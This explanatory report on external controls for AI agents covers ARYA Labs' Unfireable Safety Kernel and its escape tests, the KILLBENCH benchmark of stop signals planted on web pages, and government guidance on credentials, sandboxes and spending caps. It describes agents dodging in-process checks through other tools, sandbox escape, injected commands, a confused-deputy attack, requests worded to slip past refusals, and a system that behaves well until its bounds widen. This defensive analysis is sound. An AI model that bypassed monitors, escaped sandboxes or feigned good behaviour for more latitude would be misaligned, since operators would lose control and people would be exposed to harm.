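| Agent Kill Switch | The program that stops the agent, and the credentials that program needs |
| Rollback and Quarantine | The saved copies, and the rules that keep the agent isolated |

A Safe-Action Filter whose list the agent could edit, for example, would be no stronger than the permission boundaries that the critic objects to.

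Frameworks have some reason to leave out such details. NIST describes its framework as voluntary and says its actions are not a checklist, and a rule written around one product's settings files would soon be out of date. But a framework can require external control without prescribing a technology. It could require organisations to record where each control runs and who can change it, and to test whether the agent can change it with its own credentials.

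## The Unfireable Safety Kernel: a control in a process the agent cannot reach

The Unfireable Safety Kernel is a program that decides whether an AI system may carry out each consequential action. It runs in its own process, which is meant to put it out of reach of the system it governs. Seth Dobrin and Lukasz Chmiel, the chief executive and chief technology officer of ARYA Labs, describe the design and their tests of it in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026). ARYA Labs built the kernel and uses it in its own product.

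That product modifies itself. *ARYA* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes it as a collection of small models, each with a narrow job such as predicting heat flow, and a coordinating agent. It is not a large language model. To improve itself, the system breeds candidate changes to its own code, predicts their effects by simulation, tests the best ones and installs them. The company grades the system's autonomy from A1, where people carry out every action, to A6, where the system changes its own architecture and people audit the results. One component, the Constraint Breaker, finds and removes constraints that make solutions worse, unless they are safety-critical. The safety-critical constraints therefore have to be kept where the system cannot edit them.

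Unlike the deference in the off-switch game, the halt that Dobrin and Chmiel want should work whether or not the agent's incentives favour it.

### Four requirements

Dobrin and Chmiel assume that the agent will not cooperate, whether because of an attack, its own goals or a mistake. They do trust the operator's machines, network and keys. From these assumptions they derive four requirements:

1. The control runs in a separate process. The agent may read its interface but cannot write to its code, settings, decision logic or stored data.
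2. Every consequential action passes through the control before it takes effect, and the deployment offers no other path.
3. If the control fails, the answer is no. This applies to single requests and to the system as a whole.
4. Every allowed action leaves a signed entry in a log that outsiders can verify, and the control does not hold the key that signs the chain of entries.

Each requirement closes a gap that the others leave open. An agent can replace a guard that runs inside its own program. It can ignore even a well-protected guard if nothing forces it to ask permission. If actions go ahead whenever the guard is down, crashing the guard bypasses it. An attacker who takes over the guard could approve every action, and only an outside record would reveal this. Dobrin and Chmiel say that none of the four requirements is new in computer security and that their contribution is applying them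 together to AI agents.

### One request, from proposal to decision

Suppose the ARYA system proposes to replace the module that forecasts wear in a pump. It has simulated the change, and automatic checks have scanned the new code. The system now needs the kernel's authorisation to run the change, even in a sandbox. The request goes through four checkpoints, each of which can refuse it.

- A web server in front of the application acts as a network gate. It catches requests that would otherwise bypass the application, for instance through a port that somebody left open after testing.
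- Inside the application, a layer of software checks every request to a protected function. This is the main point of enforcement.
- A further check sits where the program is about to call the specific tool, in case someone has misconfigured the function that calls it.
- The library that contacts the kernel refuses the request itself if the kernel has stopped answering properly.

The kernel then verifies the caller's key and role and checks what the change would affect. ARYA Labs has marked part of the system as a safety-critical core, which includes the policy, the rules on autonomy, the self-modification checkpoint, the compiled kernel and the list of permitted network routes. Changing any of these requires an approval signed with the operator's key. The pump module is outside the core, so the kernel can return a signed token permitting the change. The token expires and carries a one-time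 number so that nobody can use it twice.

The log records the approval. The system then runs the change in a sandbox for up to about ten seconds, reruns its full test suite, and installs the new module gradually, rolling it back if performance drops. If the request had been to rewrite the policy without the operator's signature, the kernel would have refused it.

Two further safeguards protect the checkpoints. The build fails if a checkpoint is missing, and a background program looks for allowed actions that skipped one, though it can report them only after they have happened.

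The same is true of the log. It is modelled on Certificate Transparency, a public record that lets outsiders catch organisations that issue false certificates for websites. Anyone with the operator's public key, the policy and the original request can work out what the kernel should have decided and compare that with what it signed. The requirement covers only allowed actions, although a run of refusals could be the earliest sign that an agent is trying to escape.

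### What happens when the kernel fails

The kernel fails closed, unlike Claude Code's sandbox in its default setting. The caller treats the action as denied if the kernel is unreachable, returns an error, or sends a reply that is unreadable or has an invalid signature.

Waiting for an unresponsive kernel on every request would be slow, so the library that contacts it includes a circuit breaker. Normally the breaker is closed, and requests go through to the kernel. When the kernel has been failing, the breaker opens and refuses requests immediately. After a cooling-off period, it lets one trial request through to check whether the kernel has recovered, and refuses all others until that trial is over.

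The agent does not start if it cannot reach the kernel, and it halts consequential actions if the kernel stays unreachable for longer than the breaker allows. Dobrin and Chmiel set up this dependency with ordinary service-management tools. The kernel can run without the agent, but an agent that crashed the kernel would disable itself.

Because the kernel fails closed, anyone who can overload it can stop the company's agents. Dobrin and Chmiel accept this and leave the outage for the operator to handle. That is reasonable for a system that proposes code changes, which can wait, but less so where doing nothing is dangerous. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether the security kernel, by then a familiar design, could also keep systems safe. He concluded that it can prevent certain "faults of commission", which are harmful things the system does. Failing to act is a different kind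 of fault. If an agent controlled the cooling of a chemical reactor, a fail-closed kernel that broke down would also block the command to open the cooling valve. Such a plant would need a separate fallback that keeps the reactor safe without the agent.

### Changing the rules and using the kill switch

An agent that can send requests to the kernel might ask for more permissions, for example by registering a new tool. Dobrin and Chmiel prevent this by fixing the kernel's list of functions at compile time. None of those functions can add another. To extend the list, the operator has to rebuild and redeploy the kernel.

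Some rules must change while the system runs, such as the list of modules that a worker process may import. The kernel checks the caller's role and the form and size of the request, then passes the change to a helper process. Here, an empty list of patterns means "allow everything for this path", so the kernel treats submitting one as a privileged operation. The fixed interface rules out new kinds of permission, but a caller with the right role can still widen an existing one. How safe this is depends on whether the agent can obtain that role.

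Dobrin and Chmiel's earlier paper describes another limit that moves, a blast-radius cap on self-improvement. Its bounds widen as the system builds up a good record and shrink again after an incident. This suits a system whose faults are accidental, but a system aiming for wider bounds would have reason to behave well until it got them.

The kill switch is a numerical ceiling, set by the operator, on how much autonomy the system may use. At zero, the kernel refuses every self-modification, including harmless changes and those with a genuine operator approval. Each new change needs the kernel's authorisation, so nobody has to find and end the running program to prevent further changes.

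Setting the ceiling to zero does not stop an action already under way, though. A token issued a moment earlier might also remain usable until it expires, and Dobrin and Chmiel do not report how long a stop takes.

### The reference monitor

The design closely follows the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach a file or other resource. Anderson (1972) popularised the concept in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. He took it from a paper by Scott Graham and Peter Denning, according to Denning. A reference monitor must always be invoked, must be tamper-proof, and must be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

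Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), added general design principles. Under "complete mediation", the system checks every access, and under "fail-safe defaults", it denies access unless a rule permits it. The kernel's requirements correspond to these older ideas as follows.

| The kernel's requirement | Older counterpart |
|---|---|
| Separate process | The monitor is tamper-proof |
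| Check on the only path | The monitor is always invoked; complete mediation |
| Refusal on failure | Fail-safe defaults |
| Signed outside record | Certificate Transparency (2013) |

The four requirements do not include smallness. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026), which applies the reference monitor to financial agents, still does. Smallness matters here because the operator has to trust not only the kernel but also the log service, the helper process, the web server and the other checkpoints to work. A fault in one of them could open a path that bypasses the kernel.

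The old requirements also explain why a rule in a prompt is a weak control. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), the rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it is supposed to control, so the text can override the rule. Moving the check outside the model is "necessary but not sufficient", because the check must also cover every path.

Covering every path is the hardest requirement to verify. The kernel's build can confirm that all four checkpoints are present, but that does not prove there is no way around them. Other designs have the same difficulty. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that its monitor enforces the rules whatever the model does, provided that the monitor intercepts the actions and identifies them correctly. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) likewise explicitly assumes that the deployment has no alternative paths.

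Operating systems and target systems can block some of these paths. In *Stop Means Stop* (2026), the operating system refuses every network connection from a tool except the one to the control. This leaves open channels that don't use the network, such as a shared file that another program acts on. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), the target systems accept only the broker's credential, so they would reject the credential of an agent that bypassed the broker. Anthropic's web version of Claude Code similarly keeps the real GitHub key in a proxy.

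### The tests

ARYA Labs built a replica of its production system for the main tests because it did not want to run a hostile program on a system that held confidential data. The attacks included forged and reused approvals, and attempts to disguise a change to the core as something else. The tests became steadily more realistic.

| Test | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision function in a single process | 100 authorisation requests | No bypass |
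| Decision function on a clean virtual machine | 102 authorisation requests | No bypass |
| Full application with the compiled kernel | 6,038 authorisation requests, including 3,015 forgeries | No bypass |
| Escape-seeking program in the running application | 1,000 self-modifications | All 704 aimed at the core refused; 296 benign ones allowed |
| The same, with the autonomy ceiling at zero | 300 self-modifications, 91 of them benign | All refused |

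The first three rows total 6,240 requests. The 296 allowed changes matter because a kernel that refused everything would also have stopped all 704 attacks. With the ceiling at zero, the kernel was meant to refuse everything, and its refusal of the 91 benign changes confirms that the switch halts all self-modification, not just attacks.

The escape-seeking program was far busier than the system in normal use, which makes about ten self-modifications and then stops.

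Dobrin and Chmiel also report that, with 20 requests at a time, the kernel finished 99% of them within 497 milliseconds, compared with 920 for an earlier version written in Python. The newer version slowed down in a brief test with 100 at a time, and its behaviour under sustained load is unknown. On the production machine, it met a limit of 10 milliseconds for 99% of requests. They do not explain why it was so much faster there. For a coding agent that takes 40 actions, even half a second each would add only 20 seconds, but a system that acts hundreds of times a second would need the faster response time.

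### What the proofs cover

Dobrin and Chmiel call fail-closed behaviour their central safety claim, and they offer two machine-checked proofs of it. The first concerns a mathematical model of the checkpoints. It shows that in every possible state of that model:

a checkpoint lets the action pass, and the configuration is fail-closed ⟹ the kernel allowed the action, and the connection did not fail

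The theorem's condition about the configuration matters because a second check confirmed that the model can also reach a fail-open configuration. The theorem does not protect an operator who sets the system up that way by mistake.

The other proof covers the code itself, specifically the function that determines whether the circuit breaker lets a request through. The function has three inputs: the breaker's state (closed, open or half-open), whether the cooling-off period is over, and whether a trial request is already under way. The proof shows that in all 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, the function lets a request through only when it should. Dobrin and Chmiel also include an ordinary test of all twelve.

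This is a sound result about a very small piece of code. The function's permission only lets the library send a request to the kernel, which must still approve the action. The proof does not cover whether the kernel makes the right decision. Dobrin and Chmiel have tested the policy evaluation, token signing and log integrity, but have not proved them correct. The proof also takes its three inputs as given, and Dobrin and Chmiel have not yet established whether the breaker still detects the kernel's true condition when the system is overloaded.

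### How much the 704 refusals show

If the 704 attempts had been independent draws from the attacks the kernel will face, zero successes would be strong evidence of a low bypass rate. The highest bypass rate p compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^704 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.4%.

But the attempts were not independent. One program made all of them, against five named parts of the core, and a kernel that refuses a given kind of request once will normally refuse it every time. If attempts on the same part always succeed or fail together, there were only five independent tests, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 45%. The true number of independent tests is unknown, so neither figure is a real estimate.

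The attempts also do not represent future attacks. An attacker looks for whatever the designers overlooked, and the test program could only try what its developers had thought of. Dobrin and Chmiel say the result is evidence about the types of attack they tested and does not prove that the kernel is complete. They built both the kernel and the test program, and they have not yet commissioned an outside team to attack the kernel.

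The kernel's move from Python to Rust, its current language, shows that tests can miss differences between two versions. The Python and Rust versions gave matching results on all 1,000 test requests, and both rejected all 17 types of attack. After deployment, a more thorough daily comparison found nine differences on its first run.

Outsiders can rerun the proofs and many of the smaller tests from the public code, but not the containment run, which depended on ARYA's larger system. That run recorded the kernel's decisions but did not confirm that an authorised change took lasting effect. It also had no comparison run with a guard inside the agent's process, so it cannot show that such a guard would have done worse.

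As Dobrin and Chmiel describe the test, the attacks targeted the core and the changes outside it were harmless. The test therefore doesn't show what the kernel would do about a harmful change to an ordinary module, such as one that made the pump forecasts dangerously optimistic. Dobrin and Chmiel list a formal policy for which self-modifications are acceptable as future work. For now, ARYA's simulations and regression tests have to catch harmful changes to ordinary modules.

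A good policy may also be hard to write in advance. *Kairos* (2026) points out that whether an action is authorised often depends on where the data came from and what the user intended, which a monitor can only estimate. A monitor that can only allow or refuse will therefore err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through. *Kairos* instead lets the agent continue while the monitor holds back the action's effect, to be released or discarded later.

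The kernel's whole design also depends on the operator's key. The tests assumed that the adversary could neither read the key nor change the environment of the helper process that stores the policy. An operator who signs a harmful policy, or a thief with the key, can authorise changes to the core, though the log may reveal this later. Dobrin and Chmiel plan to require several people to sign, but so far they have only a prototype. For a company, relying on the key moves much of the risk from the agent to the few people and machines that can use it.

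### Controls inside the agent's process

Many companies use controls that run in the same process as the agent. Galileo Agent Control and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, both launched in spring 2026, work this way. A programmer attaches a check to a function, and when the agent calls that function, the check compares the input or output with the company's policy. If the policy forbids it, the check raises an error that stops the action.

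The weakness is that an agent can avoid the checks by taking a route that has none. Dobrin and Chmiel cite Galileo's own launch material, which describes an agent in production that avoided a check by taking the same action through a different tool. A compromised agent might also tamper with the check, since both run in the same process.

Galileo nevertheless put its checks there so that it could inspect every step of the agent's work, whereas an external gateway can inspect only what crosses the boundary. Such checks can also apply detailed rules about content, which the kernel omits by design. Dobrin and Chmiel suggest having the kernel run Galileo's policies at its own checkpoint, but nobody has yet built the translation between the two systems.

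Moving the decision to another machine is not enough by itself. In Authorization Fabric, a design from a Microsoft community blog, a separate service decides whether an action is allowed, but the agent's side still has to call the service and follow its decision. Under the design's instructions, builders must not leave a path around that call, but nothing in the design enforces this.

Dobrin and Chmiel overstate their case when they claim that, to their knowledge, theirs is the only shipped system in which the agent cannot choose whether to invoke the control. Claude Code's sandbox already sends network traffic from shell commands through an outside proxy, regardless of the model's output. Dobrin and Chmiel treat sandboxes as a complement to the kernel and leave them out of the comparison. A narrower claim, that no other shipped system combines all four requirements with a machine-checked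 proof, is more plausible, though they have a commercial interest in making it because they sell the kernel.

### NemoClaw: settings locked in advance

Nvidia's NemoClaw runs agents such as OpenClaw inside a sandbox. It relies heavily on limits that it fixes before the agent starts, whereas ARYA's kernel decides on each action. Nvidia's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* lists five layers.

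| Layer | What it limits | Can the operator change it while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | Which files the agent can read and write | No, the layout needs a new sandbox |
| Process | What the agent can execute | No, this needs a new sandbox |
| Gateway authentication | Which devices can reach the gateway | No, set during installation |
| Network | Where the agent can connect | Yes |
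| Inference | Which AI models the agent can use | Yes |

A locked setting has an advantage over a kernel because the agent has no request to forge. But it is less flexible, so if a task turns out to need another folder, the operator may have to rebuild the sandbox.

The network layer is more flexible, and people can gradually weaken it. When the agent tries to reach an address that is not on the list, the gateway blocks the request and asks the operator. An approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox and creates a new one. The agent cannot widen its own access, but a tired operator who keeps approving requests can widen it.

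NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent*, a page from June 2026, claims that even an agent under an attacker's influence "cannot relax its own policy". It lists an unchangeable folder for OpenClaw's configuration among the protections. But the documentation says the agent can change this folder, and it warns users not to rely on it as a boundary. The product may have changed between the two pages. The broader claim could still hold, because the gateway enforces the network policy from outside the sandbox, whatever the agent writes in its configuration. However, neither page reports an independent test.

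A control that runs in a separate process may still be exposed to the agent. According to the documentation, NemoClaw's standard arrangement runs the agent under the same user account as some of the processes that manage it inside the sandbox, so it could interfere with them or imitate them. The outer sandbox still contains the agent. NVIDIA advises users to choose a different installation if they need separate accounts, and to recreate the sandbox if they suspect this kind of compromise.

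Designers can put the boundary even lower, in the hypervisor, the layer of software that runs whole virtual machines. Schneier on Security's *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (2025) discusses a proposed hypervisor called Guillotine, which would isolate a model at the level of software, network and processor. In case all three failed, Guillotine would also have physical fail-safes, including a device that disconnects the network cables and another that floods the data centre. Disconnecting a cable doesn't depend on the kernel's code or the operator's signing key, but it also cuts off every legitimate task on that connection, so an operator would want to keep it for emergencies and use something like the kernel for everyday decisions.

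## KILLBENCH: stop signals that the agent has to read and obey

The Unfireable Safety Kernel protects only systems whose operators have installed it, and a website owner cannot install it on a stranger's agent. If someone sends an agent to copy the name and phone number of every person listed on a site, the agent runs on machines the site's owner cannot access. The owner cannot change the agent's training, prompt or settings, and may not know which model it uses.

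The owner does control the pages the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tests whether text on those pages can make a malicious agent abandon its task. In its benchmark, KILLBENCH, the text is planted as in prompt injection, but it tells the agent to stop. Anyone who supplies what an agent reads could try this, including a shop, a forum, or a company whose software returns results to other people's agents.

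The stop signal is on the page before the agent arrives, so nobody has to notice the agent first. But the signal does nothing until the agent reads the page, and it cannot undo what the agent did earlier.

### Two meanings of "external"

Lee and colleagues call their method an "External AI Kill Switch" because it acts only through the agent's environment, such as web pages and tool output. They contrast it with an internal switch, which changes the model, its system prompt or the software that runs it. Only someone with privileged access can install an internal switch.

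The kernel is external in the stricter sense used so far, because the agent cannot edit it and it works without the agent's cooperation. An agent visiting a web page usually cannot edit a stop signal there either, but the signal works only if the agent cooperates by reading the text and stopping. If the agent continues, the text does not block its next request.

| Control | Can the agent change it? | Does it need the agent's cooperation? |
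|---|---|---|
| "Never push" in a project's instruction file | Yes, if it can edit the project | Yes |
| Stop signal on someone else's website | Usually not | Yes |
| Website that refuses the agent's requests | Not without access to the site's systems | No |
| Safety kernel | No, by design | No |

The last two controls are enforced stops. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes another, which disables or slows the processors running an AI system when a trusted monitor sends a trigger. This requires control of the processors, which a website owner doesn't have.

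A website owner can still enforce limits on the site itself. If the site shows each account at most 20 phone numbers a day, that limit applies even to an agent that ignores the stop signal. But that agent keeps running and can move on to another site, whereas an agent that obeys the signal gives up the task.

### How the benchmark works

KILLBENCH covers eight kinds of harmful task on seven test websites. Five (bias, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity and misinformation) come from SafeArena, an earlier benchmark for web agents. Lee and colleagues added three that they consider less overtly toxic, namely collecting personal information, writing socially divisive content and scanning a website for security weaknesses.

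KILLBENCH has 550 harmful requests, worded to get past a model's usual refusals. Models tended to refuse blunter versions before they reached the stop signal, so the test couldn't measure whether they would obey it.

Lee and colleagues ran the requests on four kinds of agent: an ordinary text agent, a resistant agent whose operator had prepared it to ignore stop signals, an agent that also processes images, and an uncensored agent built on a version of Qwen without its safety training. They tested each of the first three with Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6.

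They compared four signals:

- The false command is handwritten text that imitates an official instruction from the platform running the agent.
- The legal notice tells people and agents that the site bans automated access, and it cites real computer-misuse laws.
- AutoGuard is text hidden from human visitors. Language models wrote candidate texts, and an algorithm selected one by trying them on a panel of models that were not in the final test.
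- The optimised string is a sequence of characters that looks meaningless to a person. A search procedure called GCG tuned it to make a model refuse.

Each signal used one fixed text throughout, placed on the second page the agent opened.

A run counts as a successful halt if the agent starts refusing at the step where the signal first appears, or at the next step, and does not resume the task. Stopping later is only a partial success, because the agent has already done some of the task. Some agents refuse before they see the signal at all, so Lee and colleagues remove those runs from the main statistic:

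halt rate = immediate halts ÷ (all runs − refusals before the signal)

With the false command, for example, the ordinary GPT-5.2 agent halted immediately in 72.4% of runs and refused beforehand in 25.1%. Excluding those refusals, its halt rate is 72.4 ÷ 74.9, or about 97%.

A language model judged whether each step was a refusal. In a check of 100 steps, its verdicts agreed closely with one human annotator's (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

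### Which agents stopped

The ordinary text agent's halt rates depended heavily on the model.

| Model | False command | Legal notice | AutoGuard | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 73% | 83% | 11% |
| Grok-4.3 | 89% | 28% | 74% | 5% |
| Qwen3.6 | 45% | 14% | 48% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 | 20% | 3% | 22% | 1% |

A website owner using AutoGuard would have immediately stopped most of the GPT-5.2 agents but only about one in five of the Gemma agents. The owner doesn't know which model a stranger's agent uses, so the best figure in the table is a poor guide to how well the signal protects the site.

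Averaging the four models shows how much the kind of agent matters. The figures for the uncensored agent come from one model.

| Agent | False command | Legal notice | AutoGuard | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text agent | 63% | 30% | 57% | 5% |
| Agent that also processes images | 71% | 37% | 70% | 4% |
| Uncensored agent | 36% | 0.2% | 39% | 0% |
| Resistant agent | 8% | 7% | 16% | 3% |

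The uncensored agent almost never stopped for the legal notice but stopped for the false command and AutoGuard in more than a third of runs. Plausibly, agents heed legal notices because of safety training but follow text that looks like a command even without it. One uncensored model is too few to establish this.

Tuning the optimised string requires full access to the model it is meant to stop, which a website owner lacks. Its halt rates are also low. Even on the model Lee and colleagues had tuned it for, it immediately halted the agent in only about 14% of runs on the three added tasks.

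The averages also depend on the mix of tasks. With AutoGuard, the ordinary Qwen3.6 agent had an overall halt rate of 48%, but only 6% to 22% on bias, cybercrime, harassment and illegal activity. The three added tasks raise the overall figure because they account for 300 of the 550 requests. For an owner worried about harassment, the halt rate on harassment tasks is more useful than the average.

Some of the halts may have had little to do with the signal. The resistant GPT-5.2 agent had a halt rate of 7% with the optimised string and 19% with AutoGuard, but its reasoning cited the signal in only about a fifth of the AutoGuard runs in which it stopped. A model's stated reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it stopped, but these figures suggest that GPT-5.2 sometimes refused late because of the request itself.

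The benchmark also does not measure harm. It counts the stop signal as having failed if the agent never halts, even if the agent fails at the task and harms nobody.

### How the results changed

The project began with AutoGuard alone. Lee and Park (2025) posted the first version of *AI Kill Switch for malicious web-based LLM agent* in September 2025. By January 2026, they were reporting that AutoGuard succeeded more than 80% of the time across a range of agents.

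The first version, which Lee and colleagues later expanded into KILLBENCH, covered only text agents and the three added tasks. When GPT-4o was collecting personal information, AutoGuard stopped it in 89% of runs, while a handwritten injection stopped it in 1%. In KILLBENCH, the two approaches are almost level. AutoGuard's average halt rate across all the agents and models is 47% and the false command's is 46%, compared with 23% for the legal notice and 4% for the optimised string.

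KILLBENCH adds SafeArena's tasks, the resistant and uncensored agents, newer models and a different way of scoring, so the drop from more than 80% to 47% does not mean that AutoGuard got worse. The drop does show how much the earlier figure depended on the choice of tests. Even in the earlier tests, AutoGuard stopped GPT-5 in 82% of runs that involved collecting personal information but in only 14% of those that involved writing divisive comments.

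The first version also included a small test of OpenAI's commercial product ChatGPT agent, with ten attempts at each of three tasks. AutoGuard stopped the agent four times on one task, twice on another and once on the third. Lee and colleagues attribute the low numbers to the product's protection against prompt injection, which treated the signal as an attack.

That points to a conflict between two safety goals. Developers want agents to ignore commands planted in web pages, because criminals plant them too. The better developers succeed at this, the less a website owner can rely on a planted command to stop an agent.

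One alternative is a recognised stop sign that developers train their agents to respect. Websites already use something similar, robots.txt, a file that lists pages automated visitors should stay away from. But compliance is voluntary, and someone who sends out a malicious agent has little reason to choose one that complies.

### Stopping legitimate agents

A stop signal can also halt an agent that is doing nothing wrong, such as one comparing prices for a customer. Lee and Park report that AutoGuard caused no significant loss of performance for benign agents. This requires an agent to obey the text during a harmful task and ignore it during a harmless one. The AutoGuard text in KILLBENCH makes this distinction harder because it instructs the agent to refuse every request. The legal notice likewise bans all automated access.

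Even a low rate of false halts can matter when most visitors are legitimate. If 1,000 agents visit a shop in a day, 10 of them malicious, a signal that stops 60% of the malicious agents and 5% of the others would stop 6 malicious agents and about 50 legitimate ones. The shop might lose more from the missed orders than it gains in protection.

If a site's owner wants no automated visitors, as with a staff directory, the signal should stop harmless agents too, and the remaining concern is agents that continue despite the signal. A shop could put the signal only on pages that a customer's agent has no reason to open, but it would then miss malicious agents that stay on the ordinary pages.

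### When an agent's instructions change

Lee and colleagues present KILLBENCH as an empirical measure of corrigibility, which is studied only in theory in the off-switch game. The benchmark records how the tested models respond to specific stop signals during specific tasks.

Stopping for a false command is weak evidence of corrigibility, however. The text comes from a website pretending to be the agent's own platform, and an agent that falls for this might still resist a genuine order from its operator. The legal notice is a better test of whether an agent respects the site owner's wishes, and agents stopped for it much less often.

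KILLBENCH uses four kinds of agent, but none of them tests what happens after an agent rewrites its own instructions. The resistant agent comes closest, although a person chose its instructions. With the false command, Grok-4.3's halt rate fell from 89% in the ordinary agent to 6% in the resistant one. The response depends heavily on instructions, which an agent with access to its own configuration may be able to edit. A halt rate measured before such an edit is weak evidence of what the agent will do afterwards.

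A website that refuses the agent's requests avoids this weakness because its server enforces the refusal, whatever instructions the agent is following at the time.

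## Government guidance on limiting what an agent can reach and spend

A company can limit its own agents in more ways than a website owner can limit a stranger's, because it issues their credentials, controls their network connections and pays their bills. In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other government agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, published joint guidance on securing agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. A summary by one of the six, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reprinted in New Business, recommends starting small, using agents only for low-risk tasks, and applying established security controls from the outset.

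On 20 August the NCSC added its own interim advice, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wrote the advice mainly for organisations that expect their agents to work with significant autonomy, and that formal guidance will replace it. In effect, the August advice is for organisations that give agents more autonomy than the joint guidance recommends.

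In both documents, the agencies assume that agents will sometimes misbehave, and they ask how to keep the damage small. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in an NCSC statement about the incidents that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough."

### Credentials and identities

An agent's reach depends largely on its credentials. Turner reports that the NCSC counts all of them as part of the blast radius, including keys for online services, keys for logging in to remote machines, permissions to act in someone's account, and sessions that are already logged in. Sessions are easy to overlook. If an employee has logged in to the company's bank in a browser that an agent controls, the agent can use the account without seeing a password.

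The usual mistake is to give an agent more access than it needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners cite a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. A narrower credential fixes this because the service enforces the limit. If the email assistant's token covers only one inbox, the mail server refuses requests for any other, whatever the assistant has read or concluded.

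The six agencies also describe an imaginary company whose purchasing agent has broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, through it, changes contracts and approves payments. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. In the logs, the trusted agent appears to be doing its job, which delays detection. So excess access can increase the loss by raising the rate of harm and by lengthening the time before anyone notices.

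The agencies want an agent's credentials to expire when the job is complete, and they want separate credentials for high-impact actions to be issued only when the agent needs them. For example, an identity service could give the agent a token that opens one database for 15 minutes and then expires without anyone having to cancel it. This limits the harm only if the agent can't freely renew the token.

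A system can also keep applying a permission that no longer makes sense. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on authorisation decisions stored when it started up. An attacker who compromises its scheduling tool can then use sensitive account functions that should have required a fresh check. The agencies' remedy is a central service that decides on every request, much as ARYA's kernel does. Every agent then depends on this service, as it would on the kernel.

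Each agent should have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register. Other systems should refuse any key not in the register. If five agents shared one key, the payment system could not count each agent's spending, and cancelling the key would stop all five. The register also protects the spending caps, because an agent that could create new identities could otherwise give each of them a fresh budget.

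The NCSC also suggests proxies that add the credential to a request without showing it to the agent, as Anthropic's web version of Claude Code does. This prevents the agent from leaking the credential, but the agent can still use it for any request the proxy's rules allow.

### Networks and sandboxes

The NCSC advises organisations to block network connections by default and allow only those a task requires. A firewall or proxy enforces the list of permitted addresses, called an allowlist. Turner reports that when an allowlist gives too little control, the NCSC suggests a proxy built for the specific service that can hold unusual communications until a person approves them.

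An agent can leak data through an address it is permitted to reach. If a coding agent needs to download software from a public code-hosting site, a filter that checks only the address would also let it upload the company's customer list there. A proxy that can distinguish between types of request could permit downloads and hold uploads. NVIDIA also recommends that companies restrict the system that turns site names into addresses, because data can leak through the lookups. It recommends company-wide lists of forbidden destinations that individual users cannot override.

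The NCSC grades both kinds of isolation on four-level scales:

| | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Unrestricted access | No outside access, with the AI model running locally |
| Computing | The agent runs alongside other work with no isolation | Dedicated hardware, separate from other work |

The highest network level requires a local model because an agent using a provider's model has to send text to the provider at every step. For many companies, that would rule out the strongest commercial models. The NCSC still considers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded in advance, the most robust choice for particularly high-risk work.

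Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* repeats the NCSC's advice to run agents in a "robust sandbox" at all times. But the NCSC warns that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in the sandbox, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration.

Separating the agent from the infrastructure that runs it limits what an escape would achieve. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC advises separating, where possible, the place where the agent's actions run, the supporting infrastructure, and the servers that run the model. If the proxy, the keys and the spending records are on another machine, a program that breaks out of the agent's sandbox still has to break into that machine to reach them. The six agencies also recommend isolating agents where they cannot write to the logs. Separation also makes the agent easier to stop, because an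 operator can cut its link to the model.

### Rates, budgets and time limits

Some agents can't do their jobs without access that could cause harm, such as access to the company's money, so the company has to limit how much they do with it. The six agencies recommend capping an agent's use of resources and interrupting tasks that run too long, but they give no figures for these limits and no method for choosing them.

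The figures matter in the guidance's own scenarios. In one, a small flaw makes a group of agents keep replanning and handing each other ambiguous tasks until the growing number of tool calls strains the system. A limit on calls per task would end this loop even if nobody understood the flaw.

The calculation is simple for money. Suppose a shop's agent may pay refunds of up to $50 each, up to 20 times a minute. A fault makes it pay refunds the shop doesn't owe. Someone notices after 28 minutes, and stopping the agent takes another 2.

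maximum loss = the smaller of (total budget) and (amount × rate × time)

Without a budget, the shop can lose $30,000 ($50 per refund × 20 refunds per minute × 30 minutes). A $2,000 budget caps the loss at $2,000, which the agent reaches after 40 refunds, in two minutes. The next table changes one variable at a time.

| Change to the original arrangement | Maximum loss |
|---|---|
| None | $30,000 |
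| Stopping is instant | $28,000 |
| Detection takes 14 minutes instead of 28 | $16,000 |
| The credential expires after 10 minutes and only a person can renew it | $10,000 |
| The agent may pay 2 refunds a minute instead of 20 | $3,000 |
| The total budget is $2,000 | $2,000 |

The lower rate limits the loss almost as well as the budget here, but only because someone notices within half an hour. If the fault began at 1 a.m. and nobody looked until 9 a.m., the slower agent could lose $48,200 and the original agent $482,000. The budget would still cap the loss at $2,000, and the expiring credential would cap it at $10,000.

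The NCSC's May advice, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, includes limits on what an agent can do and when it can act. In August the NCSC suggested running early experiments during office hours and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls had proved effective.

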